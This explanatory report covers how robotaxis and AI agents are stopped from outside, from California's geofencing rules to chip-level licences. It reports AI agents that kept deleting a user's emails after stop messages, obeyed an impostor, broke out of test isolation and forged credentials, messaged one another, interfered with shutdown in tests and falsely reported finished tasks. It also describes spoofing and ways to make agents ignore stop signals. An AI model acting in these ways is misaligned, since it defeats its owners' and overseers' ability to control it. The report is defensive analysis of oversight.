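The two minutes start only when the message arrives. The statute doesn't require the company to acknowledge a directive, so an official who hears nothing may not know whether the company is acting on it. The official can phone to ask, but during a blackout or an earthquake, whatever blocked the message may also block the call.

San Francisco's transport agency raised this problem before the rules were final, in comments prepared with the city's police and fire departments (SFMTA, 2025). The agency pointed out that the draft required backup networks, continuous monitoring and a plan for failures on the links to vehicles and passengers, but none of these for the links that emergency crews use. It asked for at least the same standard for those links. The DMV's adopted provisions on the phone line and the voice link still do not include such a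 standard.

The geofencing provisions also contain no rule for a car that the company can't reach. In its permit application, a company has to describe what its cars can do when the link fails, and which staff deal with a car stopped by a network failure. But it has no deadline for getting a directive through to each car, and it doesn't have to warn the official if one doesn't respond. A car that missed the directive and kept driving would have only its own sensors to keep it out of the fire scene.

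### An instruction sent, or a street cleared?

The California DMV's original draft was stronger, defining an avoidance area as a place where operating automated vehicles "is prohibited" until the public agency allowed them back. The version the DMV published in January 2026 instead defined it as an area that a manufacturer must "issue direction to its fleet" to leave or avoid. According to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, commenters had objected that the original draft went beyond the statute, and the department agreed.

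The change matters when a car fails to leave. Suppose a company has 20 cars near a fire. It receives the directive at 3:00 p.m. and instructs them all at 3:01. Seventeen drive away, but one is in an underground garage with no reception, one is boxed in behind a fire engine, and one has a passenger holding its door open. The company has met its deadline under the adopted wording, although under the original definition those three cars would have been operating where the rule prohibited it, or about to.

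California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes a stricter duty, stating that any automated vehicle already inside the zone "must exit" and that no others may enter. It also says violations may lead to permit restrictions or suspension, depending on the circumstances. This press release can't change the text of the rule, but the DMV has wide discretion over permits and could restrict a company whose cars kept turning up at fires, even if every instruction had gone out on time.

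The company already has much of the information needed to tell whether the street is clear. The statute requires it to monitor every car on a public road continuously, and the DMV requires the link to carry each car's location and status. The company could send the fire chief a running count of the cars still inside the area, but no provision on geofencing requires this, so the chief has to phone and ask. Either way, the count would be only as accurate as each car's last report.

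The DMV also changed how a directive ends. Under the original draft, an area stayed closed to robotaxis until the agency that had closed it cleared it. San Francisco objected that this would take up dispatchers' time, and the adopted rule lets the closure expire unless an official extends it. A lost message under the draft would have kept robotaxis off a street that was already open, but under the adopted rule, if a fire outlasts the first estimate and the extension doesn't arrive, the company may let its cars back in while crews are still working.

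### Dealing with one car

A manual override is the only tool in the table that may work without a network. The rule doesn't require manufacturers to fit one, but if a car has one, the company must train police and firefighters to use it. The company's plan for emergency crews must also explain how to approach the car, tell whether it is driving itself, disconnect its power and remove it from the road. These instructions can differ between companies, and San Francisco has asked the state to work towards standard ones.

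The April rules opened California's roads to automated vehicles of 10,001 pounds or more, including driverless lorries. The statute exempts most of these vehicles from its requirements for voice links and overrides, but their operators must still keep an emergency phone line and act on geofencing directives.

The voice link may also face a legal challenge. The law firm Covington notes that the rules that affect vehicle design could encroach on federal authority, because design standards are set by NHTSA, the national road safety regulator.

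Most of these tools rely on remote staff, and outsiders know little about them. US senator Edward Markey (2026) questioned seven companies and reported in March that they had refused to disclose how often remote assistants intervene. The companies also differed on where these staff work, what qualifications they need and how much connection delay is acceptable. Markey accepted that remote assistants can make the cars safer, but asked NHTSA to investigate.

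The missing figure matters to a fire department because requests from cars can slow the hotline, as a surge did at Waymo in December. Without knowing how often cars request help on an ordinary day, a city cannot estimate how many staff would be free to answer the hotline during a surge. A company could meet the 30-second standard for months and still fail it on the night with the most calls.

### What happens to a company that fails?

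In California, a police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law can now issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance". The officer leaves it in the car with the registration and insurance papers. The company has 72 hours to pass it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marked it as a priority because the car seemed dangerous. The police do not have to send a copy, so the DMV relies on the accused company to report the offence. The California State Assembly found it unclear how the police could confirm that the notice had arrived.

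The notice carries no set penalty, whereas a human driver would face a fine and, after enough violations, lose their licence. The notice may not apply to a car that stays in a closed area, because the geofencing duty falls on the company and an officer in the street cannot see when the company sent its instruction. It would apply more clearly to a car that drove past a barricade.

The DMV's powers over permits are a greater threat to companies. Under its 2018 rules, the department could only suspend or revoke a permit. When Cruise's cars blocked emergency crews and froze at junctions in August 2023, the department had to negotiate with Cruise to halve its fleet voluntarily. Now the DMV can reduce a fleet's size, bar it from certain roads or areas, limit its hours or require a person in each car. Asking for a hearing does not delay an immediate restriction.

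California will also fine companies whose vehicles block emergency crews for more than 30 minutes, Moon (2026) reported in October in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*. The measure, SB 1246, takes effect in 2028. Unlike the two-minute rule, the fine depends on where the car is and how long it stays there.

Thirty minutes is a long time to let a car obstruct crews at a fire before fining the company. The car that blocked an ambulance in Austin in March 2026 would have been moved well before a fine applied, because a police officer moved it within two minutes of arriving. In San Francisco's blackout, a dispatcher was still on hold about the car in Grant Avenue 21 minutes after the city's first message. Even counting from that message, a company could apparently leave a car there for another nine minutes without being fined. Crews would also have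 to record when the obstruction began and ended, which San Francisco's staff were too busy to do that night.

ABC7 San Francisco's *SF may soon fine autonomous vehicle companies for impeding emergency response* (2026) reported in July that a city supervisor was seeking to fine autonomous vehicle companies after first responders complained of blocked routes and delays.

### Have the new rules worked?

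A week after the California duties took effect, NHTSA (2026) wrote to every developer of driverless systems that it had found a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency crews over the past several months. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to basic warnings such as flares and smoke. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, called this a "functional insufficiency" and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare "edge cases".

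The letter names no company, place or date, so nobody can use it to count incidents or compare fleets. Most of the events it describes happened before July 1, so it is evidence of why California needed its rules, not of how well they work. Morrison was mainly concerned with what the cars' own software detects. A geofencing directive could keep a car away from a scene that its software would not recognise, but only after someone at the scene had found time to send one.

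Morrison promised meetings with developers by the end of July to hear their solutions, and warned that the agency would use its enforcement powers against those who did not fix serious problems. Axios took Waymo to be the main target and reported that the company declined to comment. NHTSA had not opened a formal investigation by then. Neither the agency nor the companies appear to have published what they discussed at the meetings. NHTSA's *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* also announced longer-term work on national performance standards for automated vehicles and on the first major federal safety guidance for their developers since 2017.

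At least one problem has persisted since then. One of Waymo's two recalls in November 2026 concerned cars that failed to stay stopped when police signalled to them by hand. An officer would naturally try hand signals first, because they need no radio link, phone line or prior registration.

There seem to be no public figures on how often companies meet the two-minute and 30-second limits, or on how many cars remain in an area after a directive. San Francisco asked the DMV in 2025 to make companies report how quickly they answer. The state's new reporting categories include crashes, hard braking, system failures, mileage and vehicle immobilisations, but not answering times.

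The immobilisation reports should still help. Companies must record how long each car was stuck, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle or interfered with an emergency scene, and whether several of their cars stopped at once. But a stop counts only if someone has to retrieve the car or drive it away, so the reports would omit a robotaxi that blocked an ambulance for ten minutes and then drove off by itself. Only a small share of the long stops in the San Francisco blackout met that condition.

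### The freeway ban

California's most effective halt so far came in November 2026, when the DMV restricted Waymo's permit to bar its robotaxis from the state's freeways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* links the ban to robotaxis that had driven through construction zones. The DMV's rules allow such a restriction to take effect immediately when the department finds an "imminent hazard", meaning that someone is substantially likely to be severely injured before it can finish investigating.

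The department could probably have suspended Waymo's whole fleet. It can immediately suspend any vehicles whose driving system is under an open federal recall, and Waymo's November recalls apparently covered all of its cars. It instead let the cars keep running on ordinary streets, an option it would not have had under the 2018 rules. Waymo can ask the DMV to lift the restriction by submitting data on how it fixed the problem.

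A halt of this kind is hard to jam or forge because the DMV deals with the company rather than with each car, and a company that doubts an order has time to call the department to check. Compliance is also easy to see, since any passing driver can spot a Waymo on a freeway with nobody in the driver's seat. But this kind of halt is slow. The order came two days after the last of the reported incidents.

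### Texas, Britain and the UN rules

Texas is also introducing licences that it can withdraw. *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (EMS1, 2026) reported in June that new regulations would require companies to obtain licences and prepare emergency response plans, after robotaxis had blocked first responders. A plan can tell crews how to deal with a car in their way. But Texas does not appear to have an equivalent of California's geofencing directive, so an officer in Austin who wants a whole area cleared still depends on the company's cooperation.

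Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 gives the police powers to stop and seize self-driving vehicles, and lets ministers suspend the authorisation that a type of vehicle needs to drive itself. The government must consult the emergency services likely to be affected before it allows an automated taxi service. Fire chiefs can use that consultation to ask for a way to clear vehicles from an area, but the Act does not appear to guarantee them a way to do so within a set time.

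The UN regulations of June 2026 cover the safety of the driving system and how its manufacturer demonstrates it. National law still governs the power to close a street or order a fleet off it. A robotaxi built to these regulations could therefore be subject to a two-minute directive in San Francisco but not in another country.

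## How are AI agents stopped from outside, and how have those stops failed?

A robotaxi company sends a stop order to a vehicle, but the owner of an AI agent has to decide which part of it to stop. The model only produces text, such as a request to delete an email. An ordinary program reads the request, carries it out using the accounts and tools available to it, and returns the result to the model, which then produces the next request. Perez (2026) points out in *The Law of Stop* that text resisting shutdown therefore has no effect unless the program acts on it. Whoever controls the program can stop the agent, whatever the model writes.

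Many owners, though, don't have the program in front of them and send instructions through a chat app, where "stop" is just more text for the model to read.

### Six places to halt an agent

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, lists six places where someone can interrupt a running agent and explains why interrupting it at any one of them stops only part of it. The table groups them slightly differently and adds chat messages, which many owners would try first. The times in the table are rough because nobody appears to have published comparable speeds.

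| Where to halt it | Who controls it | How fast it acts | What blocks it | What can cause a false stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A message to the agent | Anyone whose messages reach the model | When the model next reads its messages, if it obeys | The message waits in a queue, drops out of the model's memory or has no effect | An impostor's message |
| The program that runs it | The owner, or anyone with access to the machine | Seconds | The owner can't reach the machine, or the program restarts | A stolen login |
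| Its credentials (passwords and digital keys) | The owner and the services that issued them | Seconds to hours, depending on how often a service checks them | The agent has other credentials or can create new ones | A false report of theft |
| The model provider | The AI company, or whoever runs a downloaded model | Seconds for one account | The program switches to another model | A forged complaint, or an outage |
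| The host machine or network | The owner, a cloud company or a network operator | Seconds to minutes, once someone has found the machine | The agent also runs elsewhere or has another connection | A power cut or network fault |
| The chips | The data centre; in some proposals, also the chip maker or a regulator through expiring licences | Seconds to cut the power | The work moves to other chips | A hardware fault |

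Different companies usually control these places. Suppose an agent pays a firm's invoices. If the bank cancels the agent's password, the payments stop, but the agent may keep emailing suppliers that the money is coming. If the AI company cuts off the model, the program receives no new requests but may still carry out the ones it already has. Neither step reverses a payment that has gone through. Cutting a machine's power stops everything running on it, but may also destroy the records of what the agent did.

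A provider can also halt many agents at once. When Anthropic withdrew two of its models in June 2026, every agent that relied on them lost its model.

Jamming a vehicle keeps a genuine order from reaching it. An AI agent fails in the same way if a stop message never reaches the model, and the result is the same if the message arrives but the model carries on. Spoofing a vehicle means sending it a forged order, much as an impostor might give instructions to an agent. A car can check an order's digital signature by a fixed rule that rejects a forged signature every time. A model that has to judge whether a chat message is genuine also takes into account everything else it has read, so it may reject an impostor in one conversation and obey the same person in another.

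An agent can do a lot of damage while its owner is typing, so speed matters. Perez cites a study by Dhodapkar and Pishori in which an automatic monitor detected 94.7% of violations, on average 3.7 steps before they happened. If an agent takes a step every ten seconds, that is an average of 37 seconds' warning. A program could cut the agent off in that time, but a person would have to notice the alarm, decide it was real and find the right switch.

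### The inbox that kept emptying

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director at Meta who works on AI safety, could not use her phone to stop an AI agent that was deleting her emails without her approval. She was using OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a model to a person's accounts, files and chat apps. She had asked the agent to suggest emails to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she approved.

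Willison (2026) describes the screenshot Yue posted. At 6:00 p.m. she asked the agent what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, "Stop don't do anything" at 6:02 and "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03, while the agent kept issuing commands to delete more. She ran to the Mac mini hosting it. The agent stopped only when she "killed all the processes on the host", according to a message of hers quoted in IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

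By then an earlier safeguard had failed. A model can read only a limited amount of text at a time, so when a conversation grows too long, the program replaces the older parts with a summary, a process called compaction. Yue explained that her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and that her instruction to wait for approval was lost as a result. The same instruction had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. This time it was lost without any jamming, and she had no warning that it was gone.

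Yue's posts don't make clear why her later messages failed. The program may have held them in a queue until the model finished what it was doing, or it may have passed them on and the model kept deleting anyway. Better delivery would solve only the queueing problem, but a stop command that the program obeys without consulting the model would solve both. Ending the processes at the machine had the same effect, but Yue could do that only because the machine was in her home.

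The agent's reply afterwards included an apology and a promise that it would not happen again. The next compaction could erase that promise, just as an earlier one had erased the original instruction.

### Orders from a stranger

The opposite failure occurred in a laboratory test. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents on OpenClaw their own email accounts, files and chat. Twenty researchers then interacted with the agents for two weeks and were encouraged to try to break the systems. Chris owned one agent, Ash. A researcher other than Chris changed their display name to "Chris" on Discord, the agents' chat service, and asked for things that only the owner should get.

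Ash refused in the channel where the two had already been talking. Each Discord user has an ID that stays the same when the display name changes, and Ash detected the mismatch. The researcher then opened a new private channel. Ash had no record there of the earlier suspicious requests, relied mainly on the name and the tone of the messages, and treated the researcher as Chris.

At the false owner's request, Ash deleted the files that held its memory, its settings and its records of the people it dealt with. The researcher also renamed Ash and reassigned administrative access. According to the paper's summary, Ash complied with a shutdown as well, but a figure caption describes it only as beginning to prepare one. Perez writes that the agent shut itself down, and presents the case as evidence from actual deployments. It was a deliberate test, and Ash may not have completed the shutdown, but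 an agent that has lost its memory and settings can no longer do its job properly.

Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's fixed ID into the agent's standing instructions so the agent can check it in any channel. They note that this works only within Discord and gets harder when an agent uses several services. This method also relies on the model to make the check. It would be safer for the program running the model to compare the IDs and discard a stranger's shutdown order before the model reads it.

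Another researcher temporarily disabled Ash without impersonating anyone. Ash had named the researcher in a public post without asking, and the researcher complained and rejected each remedy as inadequate until Ash agreed to leave the server and refused other people's requests. This ended when the real Chris told Ash it could stay.

During this episode Ash said more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but it answered again whenever someone new wrote to it. It could not mute incoming messages or halt its own processing. So its legitimate users lost the service while the program kept running, which combines the drawbacks of a false stop and a missed stop.

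An agent's reply is therefore weak evidence that it has stopped. In several of the tests, agents reported finishing a task when the computer's state showed they had not. An owner who needs to be sure should check whether the program is still running.

OpenClaw also keeps working if its owner stops responding or loses phone signal. By default, a timer prompts the model every 30 minutes to go through a checklist. The timer is called a "heartbeat", but it doesn't check whether the owner is still in contact. In the laboratory, a bug often kept these timers from firing, which left some agents idle.

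### An intrusion with no known owner

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, stopped an intrusion by AI agents without knowing whose they were. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (July 16, 2026) says that the agents carried out tens of thousands of automated actions over a weekend from many short-lived computing environments. The company closed the flaws that had let them in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials, but it still did not know which model was behind the attack.

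The agents belonged to OpenAI, which had been testing how well its models could break into computer systems. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that the company had intentionally reduced the models' safeguards for the test. Perez, citing a later independent investigation, reports that there were about 1,200 agents and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet.

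Hugging Face could not send these agents a message they had any reason to obey. It controlled neither their program nor their model, and did not know which AI company to call. But it controlled the computers they had broken into, so it removed the agents from those machines. This was more like closing a road than stopping a car, because the agents kept running. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face with stopping the activity "on their infrastructure", which describes the limit accurately.

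Stopping the agents at their source took much longer. The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | What someone halted | What continued |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Nothing. An alarm led staff to the test, but the on-call team advised that they did not need to stop it. | The test |
| July 5 | A shared software server that agents had taken over, and the agents' credentials | Testing resumed on July 7, and agents began using another flaw to reach the internet on July 8. |
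| By July 16 | The agents' access to Hugging Face | Agents in OpenAI's tests, which set off another alarm on July 19 |
| July 20 | The cybersecurity test | Other work with the same family of models |
| July 23 | All known work with that family | One more version of the model, in light use, which staff found and shut down on July 29 |

On June 27 OpenAI had the authority and access to stop the test, as well as an alarm, but the staff on call did not think the alarm was serious enough to act on. A better switch would not have helped that day, because nobody tried to stop the test. OpenAI now says some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

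Revoking the credentials on July 5 was the right step against the access OpenAI knew about, but the agents could still find more. Later in July, agents obtained a key that let them forge administrator credentials the shared server accepted. Once an agent can forge credentials, revoking them one by one achieves little until someone also replaces the key.

Hugging Face's own stop helped OpenAI work out what had happened. After the alarm on July 19, OpenAI's staff found some Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and asked the company to cancel them. As Willison recounts, they learned on July 20 that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because the attacker had used them. By then, it had been four days since Hugging Face announced the intrusion and a week since the intrusion ended.

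During its investigation, Hugging Face asked commercial AI models to analyse the attackers' commands, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish investigators from attackers. The company switched to a model it could run on its own computers. Provider-level stops are likely to block defenders sometimes, and attackers can avoid them entirely by running a downloaded model.

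### Can a web page tell an agent to stop?

Hugging Face could lock the agents out because it ran the servers they were attacking. The owner of an ordinary website might simply add text to a page instructing any agent that reads it to stop. In *Can We Stop Malicious AI?*, Lee, Kim and Park (2026) built a benchmark, KILLBENCH, to measure how often this works.

They gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests covering eight kinds of task, such as collecting personal information, harassing people and scanning a site for security weaknesses. Everything took place on test websites. The second page in each run contained a stop signal of one of four kinds:

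- a direct command to halt
- a legal warning that cited real laws
- a string of characters that a computer had optimised to make a different model refuse
- AutoGuard, a text that an automated search had selected for leading models to judge their task illegitimate.

Agents sometimes refused a harmful request before they reached the signal. The main score leaves out those runs because the signal didn't cause the refusal. If an agent refused 40 of 100 requests on its own and halted when it read the signal in 30 of the other 60, its score would be 50%.

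The researchers also ran 250 legitimate tasks on the model GPT-5.2 to see whether the signals would leave harmless agents alone.

| Stop signal | Harmful runs halted, average | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 78.66% |
| AutoGuard | 47.1% | 22.00% |
| Direct command | 46.3% | 0.80% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.60% |
| Optimised characters | 3.7% | 48.39% |

The best single result was 98.11%, for AutoGuard against an agent that ran on Grok-4.3 and could process images as well as text. Website owners can't choose which agents visit, so the averages are a better guide, but results varied widely between models. Averaged over the four signals, agents running on GPT-5.2 halted 46.2% of the time and those running on Gemma 4 only 8.9%.

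An attacker can also tell an agent in advance to ignore such text. In tests, this lowered AutoGuard's score to 16.4% and the direct command's to 7.7%. On a model with its safety training removed, the legal warning stopped only 0.16% of runs, while AutoGuard stopped 39.47% and the direct command 36.35%. Removing safety training evidently doesn't remove a model's tendency to follow text it finds on a page.

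These figures are upper limits, because Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent that reached the second page saw the signal. On the open web, an agent might never visit the page, or might drop the signal from the text it reads. The chance of a stop is the chance that the agent sees the signal multiplied by the chance that it then obeys. If half of all agents saw AutoGuard's text, its average of 47.1% would fall to about 24%.

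Most of the signals stop legitimate agents as readily as malicious ones. With the direct command on the page, an agent doing legitimate work finished fewer than 1% of its tasks. AutoGuard was the least disruptive of the signals that worked, but it still cut the success rate from 78.66% to 22%. The signal also carries no proof of who wrote it, so if agents accept it from any page, a website under attack can use it for defense, but someone else can use it to disable other people's agents.

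Lee and colleagues suggest placing the text only on pages where an agent could do serious damage, such as payment pages. They regard it as a stopgap until websites and agents share an authenticated channel. They tested only web agents and ran each combination once. Their tests measured whether an agent halted, but not whether its task would otherwise have caused harm.

### When is it worth waiting for a human?

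A message can stop an agent only if the agent responds to it. The off-switch game, a mathematical model that Dylan Hadfield-Menell and three co-authors published in 2017, examines when an agent would have a reason to respond. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let a human decide. Only the human knows whether the action would be good or bad.

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that switching off is worth 0. The average values are:

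Act at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

Defer to the human: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Deferring is worth 4 more because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one, which replaces a loss of 10 with 0. An agent with the same goal as the human should therefore leave its off-switch alone.

This calculation assumes that the stop order arrives. Suppose it arrives with probability d, and the agent goes ahead if it receives no order. Deferring is then worth 2 + 4d, which is 6 if every order arrives and 4 if half do. A jammer that blocks every order reduces d to 0, so deferring is worth only 2, the same as acting at once, even though the agent is still obedient.

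Forged orders also reduce the benefit of deferring. If an impostor stops a good action with probability f, deferring is worth 6 × (1 − f). Once f exceeds two thirds, the agent would do better to ignore every stop order, including genuine ones. Authenticating stop orders therefore protects the agent's reason to obey as well as the owner's work.

The human may also make the wrong choice. If this happens with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth 6 − 10e. Deferring is then better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4, which is also the probability that the action is bad. Whatever that probability is, if the gain and the loss are equal, deferring is better only if the human makes mistakes less often than the agent would by going ahead. An agent that is 95% sure that an action is good has a reason to defer only if the human errs less than 5% of the time.

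Overconfidence is dangerous because the agent can use only its own estimate. If it is 95% sure when it should be 60% sure, it will undervalue a human who could have prevented many of its mistakes. Perez cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-authored the game, as arguing that only an agent kept uncertain about its objective will reliably let people switch it off.

The game explains an incentive but doesn't predict what a particular product will do. Today's agents run on language models, which may not make this calculation before deleting an email. The human in the game also knows at once whether the action is good, whereas Yue had to ask her agent what it was doing while it was deleting her emails.

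### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

A robotaxi company knows how many cars it has and can send someone to look for any that don't confirm a stop, but an agent is software, and a new copy can start while its owner is still counting the old ones. Perez notes that shutting down the server that runs an agent's program does not keep the program from starting again elsewhere. OpenAI had full control of its own computers and strong reasons to be thorough, but it found another version of the model six days after staff had reported everything shut down.

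A car is in one place at a time, and a police officer can walk up to it. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face worked from many short-lived environments, so responders who traced one might have found that the work had already moved to another. The machines hosting these environments may also belong to several companies, and a company that receives an urgent request to shut down a customer's server has to decide whether the request is genuine.

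An agent can hand work to other agents before anyone stops it. In another of the tests by Shapira and colleagues, a researcher persuaded Ash to follow a set of rules in an online document that the researcher could edit. The researcher later added rules that led Ash to try to talk other agents into shutting down. Ash also gave those agents the link to the document when they asked about it. They would still have had the link if someone had then stopped Ash.

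OpenAI's agents left messages for one another on the shared software server, unlike a car that stops at the kerb, which leaves no instructions for the next car. The messages included commands, results and credentials, so an agent could use what an earlier one had learned. On July 20 the company's staff disabled 311 storage areas the agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts the agents had created. Perez observes that this message channel was another place to interrupt the agents, one missing from the list of six sites.

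Finally, an agent may block the channel used to stop it. Jamming a car takes outside interference, and a fault in a car doesn't adapt to the repair. In controlled tests, some AI models have interfered with shutdown mechanisms so that they could finish a task, although the tests were artificial and don't show how often this would happen in ordinary use. A model can act only through its program, so the danger depends largely on what that program is allowed to do. An agent that can only read a calendar can't block its owner's order, but one with administrator rights on the machine that runs it could delete the stop command, lock out the person who would send it, or start a copy of itself on another server.

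## Can permission that expires replace an order that must arrive?

A jammer can keep a machine running by blocking the order to stop. This doesn't work if the machine may run only while someone keeps renewing its permission, because blocking the renewals eventually stops it. Anyone who wants to keep it running against its owner's wishes then has to forge renewals, which digital signatures make hard.

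The protection comes at a price. The machine doesn't stop when someone decides that it should, but only when its current permission runs out.

### From train pedals to leases

On many electric trains, the driver has to hold down a spring-loaded handle or pedal. If the driver collapses and lets go, the train cuts its power and applies its brakes. This dead man's switch works without a message from outside, and nobody has to notice that anything is wrong.

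But a pedal detects only weight, so a driver who has collapsed can still hold it down. In January 2003 a driver near Waterfall, south of Sydney, had a heart attack at the controls, and the weight of his legs apparently kept the pedal down. The train took a bend far too fast and overturned, killing him and six passengers. Many railways also use a vigilance device, which requires the driver to respond to periodic prompts, and each response allows the train to keep running for only a limited time.

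Computer scientists adopted time limits to solve a different problem. A server may let another computer keep a copy of a file and promise that nobody will change the original without that computer's approval. If that computer then crashes, the promise could block everyone else's changes forever. In 1989 Cary Gray and David Cheriton of Stanford University proposed putting a time limit on such promises, and called them leases. A server that can't reach the lease holder waits for the lease to expire. Many home and office networks lease addresses to devices in the same way, and a device normally asks to renew its lease halfway through.

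Website certificates are a closer parallel to a blocked stop order. A website proves its identity with a certificate, which the issuer can cancel if someone steals the site's key. But an attacker who controls the connection can block the browser's check for cancellations, and many browsers connect anyway when the check fails. The industry has responded partly by making certificates expire sooner. In April 2025 its standards group, the CA/Browser Forum, voted to cut their maximum life from 398 days to 47 by March 2029, though a thief could still use a stolen key for weeks.

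### A licence for every part of a chip

James Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building a dead man's switch into the chips that train and run AI models. Petrie sees no reliable way to send an "off" signal to stolen or smuggled chips, because a government might not know where they are and their new owner could keep them behind shielding with no internet connection. His design doesn't need a signal because the chips stop unless their owner obtains new licences.

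Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a new random number and sends it, probably through the chip's owner, to an authority that can approve the chip's use. The authority signs a licence for that number and returns it. If the signature is valid, the block adds a set amount to its usage allowance. An old licence won't work again because it doesn't match the new number.

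The allowance starts at zero when the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation that the block permits. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops working. Each block would do a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or directing data left or right inside the chip, so a chip with enough stopped blocks would be useless.

Petrie estimates that the circuit for checking signatures needs about 9,000 logic gates, or roughly 40,000 transistors at four per gate. Ten thousand blocks would therefore need 400 million transistors. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 billion, so the blocks would use about 0.5% of them. The estimate leaves out the circuitry that collects the random numbers and delivers the licences, and Petrie accepts that fitting in so many blocks could complicate the chip's layout.

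The large number of blocks is meant to defeat tampering. If an attacker has a 99% chance of bypassing each block without damaging the chip, the chance of bypassing 1,000 blocks this way is only about one in 23,000. But this assumes that the attempts are independent. If all the blocks share a design flaw, a method that works on one may work on all of them. Petrie therefore suggests mixing several designs on each chip, including some that resist quantum computers and some that use no cryptography.

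Petrie did not build or attack a chip, so the case for the design's security rests on argument and on published figures for the component circuits. The main opponent Petrie considers is a secret billion-dollar project trying to unlock more than 10,000 chips. A national government would be a harder opponent to defend against, since it might be involved in making the chips or know of unpublished weaknesses in the cryptography.

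Counting operations avoids the need for a clock, which someone could slow down or reset, but it also means a licence has no fixed end date. If a licence allows enough operations for 24 hours at full speed, a chip running at a quarter of that speed can make it last four days, and a chip that sits idle with its power on can keep it indefinitely. The authority can limit how much computing happens after it stops issuing licences, but not when it happens. This works well for preventing a large training run, which needs an enormous amount of computing. It does less to stop an AI agent that is deleting someone's files, because that takes very little.

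### Working out the trade-off

When permission expires after a set time, the system's behavior depends largely on T, how long each permission lasts, and r, the time between renewals. To stop the machine, the issuer refuses the next renewal. The machine then keeps running until its current permission expires, which takes between T − r (if the next renewal was about to happen) and T (if the last one had just gone through).

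The same arithmetic gives the longest outage that is sure not to stop the machine. In the worst case, the connection fails just before a renewal is due, when T − r of the old permission remains. If the machine keeps trying to renew and succeeds within that time, it does not stop.

| Permission lasts (T) | Renewed every (r) | Runs on after a decision to stop | Outage it can always survive | Renewals a day |
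|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 20 seconds | 40 to 60 seconds | 40 seconds | 4,320 |
| 24 hours | 12 hours | 12 to 24 hours | 12 hours | 2 |
| 24 hours | 1 hour | 23 to 24 hours | 23 hours | 24 |
| 7 days | 1 day | 6 to 7 days | 6 days | 1 |

An agent that takes a step every ten seconds could take six more steps before a 60-second permission expired, but 8,640 before a 24-hour permission did. However, a machine with 60-second permission might stop every time its connection dropped for a minute, while one with 24-hour permission could lose contact at noon and keep working until midnight.

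The longest outage a machine is guaranteed to survive, T − r, is always shorter than the longest run-on, T. An owner who wants a machine to survive a 12-hour outage must therefore accept that it may keep running for more than 12 hours after a decision to stop it. Renewing a 24-hour permission every hour instead of every 12 hours nearly doubles the guaranteed outage, from 12 hours to 23, and leaves the longest run-on at 24 hours, but it also lengthens the shortest run-on from 12 hours to 23.

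Frequent renewals also require issuing licences at a high rate. One of Petrie's calculations assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block a day. That comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. Renewing each block's licence every 20 seconds would take 50 million licences a second.

Petrie's main answer to a broken network is licences that last for days, which leaves time to restore contact by another route, such as a satellite link or a hand-carried storage device. This makes jamming much less useful, because the jammer has to keep every route blocked for days while people look for the source. But it also delays a genuine stop by the same amount. A three-day delay hardly matters for a smuggled chip that might otherwise run for years, but a three-day licence issued on a Friday would have outlasted the weekend in which OpenAI's agents attacked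 Hugging Face.

If a computer renews expiring permission automatically, one message still has to arrive, because whoever wants the machine stopped must tell that computer to refuse. If a fire chief's call to a robotaxi company doesn't get through, the cars will drive on because the company's server keeps renewing their permission. The issuer could instead require a person to approve every renewal, so that the person's silence also leads to a stop. That is practical twice a day, but at 4,320 times a day someone would soon write a program to press the button, and the person's silence would no longer stop the machine.

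### Agents whose passwords run out

Owners can apply the same idea to an AI agent by giving it credentials that expire. Many online services already give programs a digital key that is valid for perhaps an hour, and the program uses a separate, longer-lasting secret to obtain the next one. If the issuer refuses to renew the key, the agent loses access to its owner's email account or cloud storage when the current one expires.

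If an agent's keys last an hour and are renewed every half hour, it keeps its access for 30 to 60 minutes after someone decides to stop it, and it can keep working through a half-hour outage. An hour is far too long when an agent is emptying an inbox, as Summer Yue's was. A 60-second key could have ended the deletions without her having to run to the machine, if she could have used her phone to reach the service that issues the keys.

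An email service could instead check with the issuer before every action. A cancellation would then take effect almost at once, but the agent would lose access whenever the service couldn't reach the issuer, which is the same trade-off with T close to zero.

Expiry limits an agent only at services that check the credential. Suppose an agent starts a copy of itself on another machine. If the copy has the current credential, it loses access when the original does. If it also has the secret used for renewals, the issuer must refuse to renew access for both. Expiry doesn't affect a copy that never had a credential, which can still read public websites, open accounts or use a stolen password. Expiry also doesn't stop an agent that can forge credentials, as some of OpenAI's agents could in July.

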